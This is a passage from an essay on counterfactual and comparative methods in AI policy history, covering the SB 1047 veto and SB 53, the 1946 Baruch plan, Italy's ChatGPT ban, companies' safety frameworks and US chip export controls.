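1. Clarity: specify what changes and which outcome the change affects.
2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to the outcome must be compatible with each other and with the change.
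3. Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible. This is the minimal-rewrite rule.
4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles must fit well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they must also fit well-established statistical patterns.
6. Projectability: they should have other implications that someone can check against real events.

Logical consistency is easy to violate without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century. One way to support this is to suppose that Americans would have invented cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years earlier should also predict railways. The claim that pressure from rivals would have made Google release a chatbot just as early without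 OpenAI has a similar problem, because most of that pressure came from OpenAI.

A clear counterfactual includes how the change comes about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) gives the example of a kitchen with no oatmeal. If nobody has been shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there may still be bread. Similarly, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state would have been different if the legislature had rejected the bill, because a legislature that has passed one safety bill will probably pass another.

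Virmajoki argues that the minimal-rewrite rule does not always apply, since a far-fetched change can still help to explain an event. But showing that an outcome was contingent requires a small change. An outcome that would have been different if Napoleon had owned missiles may still have been the same under every choice that people at the time could have made. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), suggest considering options that decision-makers discussed and narrowly rejected. They also advise against following the consequences so far ahead that other things would not plausibly have stayed the same.

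### Critical junctures

Many accounts of how institutions develop describe long stable periods interrupted by short unsettled ones. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution. For instance, a crisis that transforms a country's political parties may leave its courts unchanged.

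Capoccia and Kelemen also think political scientists have borrowed too much from economic models such as Arthur's island, where a few drivers' reactions settle which side of the road everyone uses. In Europe, powerful people often made that choice. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent.

They measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up close to certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. One way to combine them is:

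criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the outcome's lowest probability just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose that decisions taken over one month raise the probability of an outcome five years later from 0.1 to 0.6. The part in square brackets is 0.33, the logarithm of 60 is 4.1, and the score is 1.4. If the same change had taken a year, the score would be 0.5. For a late decision that raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the part in brackets is only 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to clarify what two people disagree about when they argue for different turning points, and don't expect historians to calculate scores.

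The main example is Germany in January 1933, described by the historian Henry Turner in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*. Turner argued that a military regime was still possible by then, but a return to full democracy was not. Roughly a dozen men decided between a military regime and a government under Hitler, and Turner concluded from documents that they had been free to choose. He also argued that a military regime could have lasted, because the army could control public order and the Nazis were losing votes. One month of decisions led to twelve years (144 months) of Nazi rule, so the temporal leverage was 144 before taking the logarithm.

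Turner had to establish both that the men could have chosen differently and that a different choice would have changed the outcome. People often prove only the first. If there is a 75% chance that a decision could have gone the other way, and a 50% chance that the outcome would then have changed, there is a 37.5% chance that the outcome depended on the decision.

The probability jump doesn't settle this either, because it measures change over time instead of the difference between one choice and another. A bill's chance of becoming law might rise from 50% to 95% in a week because a court removed an obstacle, even if nothing legislators did that week made a difference. A large jump suggests where to look for an important choice, but showing that there was one still requires the do-contrast.

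### Near misses and repeated chances

A critical juncture can end with everything as it was before. Suppose a democracy has a 95% chance of surviving the decade, which falls to 40% during a crisis and returns to 95% when its leaders handle the crisis well. Comparing the probabilities before and after the crisis shows no change. P₀ in the formula is therefore the lowest probability during the juncture, so the jump in this example is 55 points.

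Near misses such as this are valuable evidence. Capoccia studied European democracies between the world wars, including some that survived serious crises, so he could compare leaders' decisions where democracy survived with those where it collapsed. Someone who looked only at the collapses could not tell which decisions made the difference. Studying only the AI safety laws that passed would cause the same problem. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a volume edited by Collier and Munck, favors a definition in which a juncture is critical only if it leaves a lasting legacy. That definition is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it still has to study near misses under another name.

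The history of European Union law shows how to tell a turning point from a step that would have come anyway. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the governments that agreed did not foresee its effects. It gave the court a steady flow of cases, which the court used to turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution. The court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964 gave European law priority over national law and let individuals rely on it. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that the court might well have made these rulings later if it had not made them then, even though they look more important than Article 177. The court always had a motive to expand its own power, and cases kept arriving.

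A decision is therefore more likely to only delay an outcome if the people who want that outcome keep wanting it and regularly get another chance. It is more likely to matter in the long run if the opportunity was rare, as with a clause in a founding treaty.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing systematically uses evidence from within a single case to compare explanations of it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it. For example, an analyst could use them to test whether a clause in an AI law exists only because of one adviser.

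- A straw-in-the-wind test is weak in both directions. The adviser once wrote an article recommending such a clause, but so did other people.
- A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis should pass. The adviser must have been in contact with the drafters before the clause appeared. If not, the hypothesis is in serious trouble, but plenty of people without influence also had contact.
- A smoking-gun test strongly confirms a hypothesis if it passes. An email might show a drafter pasting in the adviser's words and remarking that nobody else had thought of the idea. Most influence leaves no such email, so failing to find one means little.
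- A doubly decisive test is strong in both directions. A complete drafting history could show either that the adviser inserted the clause or that it was there before the adviser arrived.

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, replaces pass and fail with probabilities. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

The table applies the rule to an analyst who starts with even odds. The probabilities of finding the evidence are made up to show how the tests differ.

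| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the hypothesis if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Real evidence often falls between these types. Suppose a state adopts one of two rules for reporting AI incidents, and an analyst thinks the rule other states end up with is equally likely to have been contingent on this choice or convergent. The analyst then finds letters in which officials elsewhere plan to copy whichever rule passes. If the chance of finding such letters is 0.6 when the outcome was contingent and 0.2 when it was convergent, the odds that it was contingent rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If the analyst searches the same files and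 finds no letters, the chances of that result are 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%. An analyst who started at 20% would reach 43% after finding the letters.

A fact that fits a hypothesis well can still lower its probability if it fits the alternative even better. Weak evidence can add up. Five independent facts, each 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, raise its probability from 50% to 88%. Five newspaper articles based on the same press release aren't independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

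Bennett also shows how historians can check their own reasoning. A historian whose confidence rose from 40% to 95% must have found evidence about 28 times as likely under the favoured explanation as under the alternatives. A historian who thinks the evidence was weaker than that should be less confident. However, the probabilities are usually subjective, and critics say that putting numbers on them gives a false sense of precision. Bennett knew of no full-scale study that had used explicit numbers throughout. Still, assigning numbers makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong, which is easy to forget when evidence seems to confirm what they already think.

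### California's veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, exactly one year later, signed SB 53, a law on the same subject by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The table compares the main provisions of the bill and the law, based on *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

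| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
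| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

The veto is an unusually good subject for a counterfactual because one person made the decision, the legislature had already passed the bill, and what would have become law is known exactly from its text. But what difference the veto made depends on which outcome is considered.

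California got a law about catastrophic risks from advanced AI despite Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and it would also have had one if he had signed the bill. The existence of such a law was therefore a convergent outcome with respect to his decision, and the veto only delayed it by about a year. We have to guess less here than usual because the less favourable branch is the one that happened. The conditions for a delay effect were also present, since Wiener still wanted a law and the legislature meets every year. The state senate had passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and it gave final approval to SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

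However, if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047, California might still have no such law. A defeated bill can help a later one pass, and in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) acknowledged that this one had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its annual audits. If the veto had changed only the date, these main duties should have reappeared, so the date-only hypothesis fails this hoop test.

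The path from the veto to the weaker text is also documented. When Newsom rejected the bill, he announced he would work with a group of experts on an alternative. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead, and he soon rewrote SB 53 to require safety plans and reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds key elements of the experts' report in the final law, and the legislature praises the group's recommendations in the law's opening findings.

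Bargaining in 2025 also affected the contents of SB 53, so the veto did not settle every detail. At one stage the bill included outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits were removed before Newsom signed the bill.

Newsom's reasons matter too, because they determine which alternatives were realistic. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi did not believe this was the real reason, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering more models. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. This suggests that he objected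 mainly to how much SB 1047 demanded of developers, rather than to its narrow scope. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed SB 1047, as Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Newsom had also asked for rules based on more evidence, and the experts' report partly met that request. A lighter bill might therefore have become law in 2024, but a broader one almost certainly would not have.

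It is harder to say how long the difference in contents would have lasted. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, developers might have challenged it in court, or legislators might have weakened it before the audits began. A strict law already in force in California might also have increased support in Congress for the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. But the veto may also have affected laws outside California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would build on both. The veto probably made American AI safety law less demanding for at least a few years, but whether it has a long-run effect depends on what Congress does.

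### The threshold that outlasted its order

Both Californian texts use the figure of 10^26 training operations, meaning calculations such as additions and multiplications. The figure came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more operations than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure was already in SB 1047, and legislators later put it in SB 53 and in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

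The drafters might have arrived at the same number separately. They tend to like powers of ten, and in 2023 they would have wanted a threshold just above existing models (outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations). The shared number is therefore only moderate evidence of copying. The wording is much stronger evidence, because the order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all refer to a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that independent drafters would be unlikely to choose.

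The threshold could have been a different number, as it was in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators agreed in December 2023, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If Biden's order had used that figure, California might well have used it too. Lawmakers would probably have adopted some computing threshold anyway, because they wanted a simple way to exempt small developers, but the exact number in American law seems to have depended on the order.

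The figure of 10^26 operations is still used, but it has become less useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two thirds every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026.

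A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if it is among the best in the world. Its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it or report its safety incidents to the state. Some duties can still apply, because the law treats companies and models separately. Once a company has trained a single model above the threshold, or started to, it counts as a frontier developer, and the law protects its safety staff from being fired for reporting catastrophic risks from its smaller models. But a company that built one of the world's best models without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law.

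In MacAskill and his co-authors' terms, the threshold has high persistence, but its significance is falling because each year it stays in force adds less safety than the year before. An analyst who counted the laws that contain it would overestimate the lasting influence of Biden's order.

The veto also affected how the computing threshold can be changed. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed it by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047's $100 million minimum cost would have stayed in place, however, so a dangerous model that cost less would have been exempt whatever computing threshold the agency chose. Newsom's complaint about smaller models now looks better founded than it did in 2024, although it applies equally to SB 53,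 which he signed.

### Was international control of the atom a real alternative?

People who want an international agreement on AI often look back to 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and offered to give them up. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mines, and inspectors would look for secret activities. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working.

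Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then negotiate controls. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

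International control could not work without the Soviet Union, which refused to agree, so the plan was not close to succeeding despite its ten votes. To call international control a real alternative, we need to identify a small change to events that would have persuaded Joseph Stalin to accept it.

Two such changes would meet the minimal-rewrite rule. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, urged President Harry Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to halt work on bombs if it agreed to do the same. The cabinet split over the idea. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the report on which Baruch based his plan. The report didn't include the punishments or the rule on vetoes that Baruch added, and Truman could have sent someone willing to present it unchanged. Truman could realistically have made either choice,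 but it is much less clear that either would have changed the Soviet response.

The most familiar evidence against the claim that a gentler American offer could have worked is the Soviet Union's rejection of Baruch's plan. This is almost useless as a test, because a government willing to accept a gentler plan would probably have rejected Baruch's too. Suppose the prior chance that a gentler offer would have worked was 10%. If rejection was 90% likely from a government open to such an offer and 99% likely from one that was not, the rejection lowers that chance only to about 9%. The Soviet bomb programme is not much better evidence. Stalin had made it a top priority in August 1945, but a cautious leader might have kept building while he negotiated. The United States also kept building during the negotiations, and tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

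The Soviet Union's own proposal is stronger evidence. In June 1947 it offered periodic inspections of nuclear facilities that governments had declared, but it rejected international ownership. A government that objected only to Baruch's additions would probably have offered something closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. If this proposal was four times as likely to come from a government opposed to the whole idea as from one opposed only to the additions, the 9% falls to about 2%. These figures are rough judgements, but the conclusion fits David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which drew on Soviet sources and found that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb.

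The projectability criterion can also be used to test the explanation that no Soviet government would ever accept foreign inspectors. That explanation should hold in later decades, but in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to on-site inspections under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The obstacle was therefore more specific to Stalin's government and to a time when only the United States had the bomb. So no realistic American choice in 1946 would probably have achieved full international control. More limited controls eventually became possible, as the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 showed, and a less hostile start might have brought them sooner.

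This case is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI agreement is possible, because the balance of power is different now and other leaders may not share Stalin's distrust of inspectors. It does show that an offer can win wide public support without being close to success. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) found that support for radical control schemes in this period could be broad yet tenuous or cynical.

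### Hindsight and convenient alternatives

Knowing how events turned out makes the outcome seem more likely than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different one of four outcomes. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, based only on the events before it. People who had heard no outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had heard that the British won gave it about 57%. People who had heard one of the other outcomes also rated that outcome as more likely, even though the four outcomes could not all have happened.

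Hindsight bias makes outcomes look more convergent than they were. Capoccia and Kelemen cite historians who complain that explanations based on large impersonal forces do the same, because they ignore how uncertain things were for the people involved. A common remedy is to imagine in detail how events could have gone differently, but this can create the opposite bias. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found in 2001 that experts on the Cuban missile crisis gave higher probabilities to a violent ending after considering the possible violent endings one by one. Someone might put the chance of war at 30%, then give 20% each to an accidental launch, an American invasion and a clash at sea. If only one of these could have started the war, the separate chances add up to 60%. A historian who lists a dozen ways that SB 1047 could have become law may likewise overestimate how close it came.

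Experts also judge close calls in ways that protect their theories. In research published in 1998, Tetlock found that they tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently if those claims threatened their general beliefs. When their own forecasts failed, though, they were quick to say that the predicted event had almost happened. This is the most serious objection to the method, and Tetlock and Belkin had raised it themselves. They found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. On AI, whether someone imagines that another company would have stepped in can depend on whether they already believe that competition or great leaders decide what happens.

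Virmajoki isn't troubled by this and recommends mapping the possible histories that each theory allows, which helps show where theories disagree. But funders and legislators also need some estimate of how likely each history was, and the mapping doesn't provide one. Analysts can rely less on invention by using alternatives that people wrote down at the time, such as Stimson's memorandum or the text of SB 1047. Before looking for a piece of evidence, they can also state how likely it would be under each explanation and ask someone who holds the opposite view to do the same. If the two agree on those likelihoods, the evidence can bring their views closer together even when they start far apart.

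Analysts can guard against hindsight better when a decision has not yet been made. Before a governor acts on a bill, they can record the probability of each later outcome if the governor signs it and if the governor vetoes it. Only the forecasts for the choice the governor makes can be tested directly, but nobody can revise the others to fit what happened.

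## Comparing countries and companies when there are few cases

Even a forecast recorded in advance can be checked only against what happened. To learn about the effects of a different choice, analysts can look for a country or company that made it, such as a country that did not block a chatbot when its neighbour did. Economists call this comparison a natural experiment if events, rather than researchers, determined who made which choice. AI policy has produced several, but most involve only a handful of countries or companies.

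### What the comparison has to assume

Suppose a country starts requiring companies to report AI incidents, and reports rise from 40 a year to 70. In a neighbouring country with no such law, they rise from 50 to 65. Difference-in-differences, the most common method, subtracts the neighbour's increase from the first country's, which gives an estimated effect of 15 reports a year (30 − 15). The countries can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the law, reports in the first country would also have risen by 15.

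Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Similar trends in earlier years make it more believable, but no data can confirm it, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the first country without its law. The assumption also depends on whether the rise is measured in number of reports or in percent. If reports would have risen by the same percentage in both countries, the first would have reached 52 without the law, so the law added 18.

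When no single neighbour is a good match, synthetic control builds a comparison from a weighted average of several, say 60% of one country and 40% of another. Researchers choose the weights so that the average closely tracks the first country's record before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the law. A close match over many years is more reassuring than one over a few months, which could easily be luck.

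Both methods also assume that no other change happened in only one of the places at the same time, and that the law in one place did not affect the others.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after responding to the authority's objections. Italians had little time to prepare for the sudden ban, so economists could compare them with people in nearby countries.

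In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers with a listed employer became about 50% less likely to release a version of a program, but their release rate then recovered.

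A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 developers, added Spain and used broader measures of output. This time they found no significant overall effect on how much developers produced. Less experienced developers did slightly more. For two business days they were about 10% more likely to do any recorded work, and then this effect shrank too.

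The 2023 result was the only significant one among eight comparisons, which covered four measures of activity for developers with and without a listed employer. If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The 2024 paper corrected for multiple comparisons, and an improvement in the quality of less experienced developers' work remained significant. It also repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban and found little effect.

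In the 2024 data, about 23% of developers produced something on a given day. The 95% confidence interval for the ban's effect on this share runs from −0.9 to +2.1 percentage points, which seems to rule out a large overall effect. But the calculation treats each developer as separate evidence, even though only Italy had a ban. Anything else that happened only in Italy that week would have affected all of its developers at once.

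Many Italians could also get around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban began, and GitHub's AI coding assistant remained available. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies both the ban and its lifting, using France or Portugal for comparison. Studying both helps because a real effect of the ban should reverse when it ends.

The ban is good evidence about its effects over a few days in April 2023. It can't show what a permanent block would have done, because developers who expected one might have switched to other tools, and companies might have built those tools.

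### Did the first safety framework lead to the rest?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. Within a year and a half, most leading American developers had published similar policies. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or all of the companies, including Anthropic, may have been responding to the same outside pressure.

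| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| September 26, 2023 | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a general guide to such policies |
| October 2023 | The UK government asks leading companies to describe their safety policies before its Bletchley summit |
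| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish frameworks by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (in draft) publish as the Paris summit approaches |

The publication dates suggest that summits mattered a great deal. Of the six large American developers that followed Anthropic, all but OpenAI published their policies in the two weeks up to the opening of a summit, though these two-week windows made up only about 8% of the period. Meta, the clearest case, could have copied Anthropic's policy at any time for 16 months but published its own framework a week before the deadline.

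The wording of the frameworks suggests limited copying. Anthropic's most distinctive idea was a ladder of "AI Safety Levels", modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI graded each type of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels". Google DeepMind's framework also refers to a wider conversation about "responsible capability scaling", which was the UK government's phrase, not Anthropic's. The frameworks mainly share a structure, in which reaching a dangerous capability triggers a safeguard. METR described the same structure only a week after Anthropic, so it had evidently been working on the idea too.

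Mistral in France and Zhipu in China made the promise in Seoul but missed the deadline, and DeepSeek never signed. All three could read Anthropic's policy, so the example alone was not enough to produce a framework. A public promise was not enough for Mistral and Zhipu either. Pressure from the American and British governments may explain the difference, but these three companies also differ from the American companies in size, language and home market, and three cases can't separate these factors.

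Anthropic's policy may still have made a difference. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and say what they would do on reaching them, much as Anthropic had already done. Its framework, the first, may therefore have created part of the shared pressure. If so, subtracting the effect of the summits would also subtract some of Anthropic's influence.

Without Anthropic's policy, most of these companies would probably still have published some kind of safety document by 2025, because governments were already asking for one. It is less certain that they would have used the same structure, which seems to have come from a small group of people at Anthropic, METR and a few other organisations. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks, so new ones are even weaker evidence of whether companies would have followed Anthropic's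 example voluntarily.

### American chip controls and Chinese developers

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. We can't observe what would have happened in China without the controls, so every estimate of their effect relies on a constructed alternative.

The clearest effect is on chip manufacturing. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first machine for making the most advanced chips in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. The article argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Instead, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese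 company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Despite the controls on buying chips, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total. Studies of Chinese AI since 2022 therefore measure the effect of the controls as enforced, and stricter enforcement could have a larger effect.

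AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. At that price, a fixed budget buys 63% as much computing. It also reports that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, so lower spending would explain more of the gap in computing power than higher prices would. But the controls may also have reduced spending. DeepSeek's founder has complained that his problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips, never money.

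It is much harder to find an effect on the quality of models. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures don't measure the controls' effect on the lag, because the series starts after the first controls and has no earlier period for comparison.

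Moonshot, a Chinese company with about 300 employees, released a model in July 2026, Kimi K3, that came close to the best Western ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports two explanations from industry observers: scarcity of chips had pushed the company to use them more efficiently, and Chinese developers could easily rent chips abroad.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used more cases. It compared Chinese companies on the Entity List, a US list of restricted buyers, with companies not on it. Listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency. These figures don't transfer directly to AI developers, because the list covers many industries and the US government chooses which companies to list.

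*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often GitHub users copied language-model projects around major American policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This fits the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. But Chinese open AI was already growing fast, which makes the parallel-trends assumption doubtful, and the paper reports an association rather than a proven effect.

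Controls can also change what outsiders can measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners a reason to keep their largest machines secret. Its database covers only 10% to 20% of Chinese computing performance, although that share has stayed fairly steady.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A new American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers foreign data centres that rent out more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

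If the rule removed that entire quarter, and the time between models depended only on computing power, a six-month gap between releases would become eight months. This is a crude estimate for an average developer. According to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training, mostly from overseas providers, and expects its own six-month gap to reach a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

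Nobody can measure the rule's effect yet, because some operators that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). The rule also may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind it had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power.

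At almost the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder for rivals to distill their models, which means training new models on the answers. This was part of the reason Zhipu's next flagship was already behind schedule in November, so the rule didn't cause that part of the delay.

The best comparison may be between Chinese developers. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than others do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If the rule matters, releases from Moonshot and Alibaba should slow more than those from Zhipu and DeepSeek. But with only four companies, the evidence would be weak even if all of them fit this prediction.

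### The arithmetic of a handful of cases

When one country or company changes policy, analysts often judge the estimated effect with a placebo test. They repeat the calculation for each comparison country or company as if it had made the change, then rank all the estimates. Italy and its three comparison countries give four estimates. If Italy's were the largest, the p-value, or the chance of a result at least this extreme if Italy's ban had no effect, would be 1/4.

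With one treated unit among N, this test can never give a p-value below 1/N. For five companies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, however large the effect, so a result of 0.2 is not evidence that a policy failed. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 20 companies. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also used synthetic control with 25 EU countries to study searches for ways around the ban, so a placebo test could give a p-value as low as 0.04.

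Treating several units helps because the smallest possible p-value becomes one divided by the number of ways to choose them. There are six ways to choose two companies from four, so the p-value in the comparison of Chinese developers can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so a regulator could reach 0.05 with only six companies by drawing lots to decide which three must follow a new rule first. The lottery matters because the calculation assumes that every group of three was equally likely to be chosen, whereas governments usually target whoever has the most at stake.

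Ten countries with the same outcome leave as much statistical uncertainty as ten identical reruns. If ten countries independently adopt AI safety laws and none repeals its law, the true repeal rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 5%.

The ten countries may not be independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among some 350 peoples, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had inherited or borrowed their customs from the same source. If the ten countries had copied their laws from three originals, and those that copied the same original always kept or repealed the law together, there would be only three independent cases, and the limit would rise from 26% to 63%.

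The laws would also be new. If each had been in force for two years without a repeal, the record would cover a combined 20 years. Assuming a constant repeal rate, this is compatible with up to 15% of the remaining laws being repealed each year on average, and up to 78% being gone within ten years. A short record without reversals is therefore weak evidence that an early choice will persist.

### Spillover and the choice of cases

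A policy in one place often affects the places used for comparison. To get ChatGPT back into Italy, OpenAI introduced a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. Comparing Italy with France would show no effect on access to the form, because both countries received it. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If a company on the Entity List loses customers to an unlisted rival, comparing the two overstates the listed company's loss by adding the rival's gain to it.

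The remote-access rule could have the same problem. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If it gets them, fewer may be left for Zhipu and DeepSeek. That would slow those companies too and make the rule's effect look smaller than it is.

Analysts also need cases with both outcomes, just as Capoccia needed democracies that survived as well as ones that collapsed. Studying only companies that have safety frameworks can't show what leads companies to adopt them.

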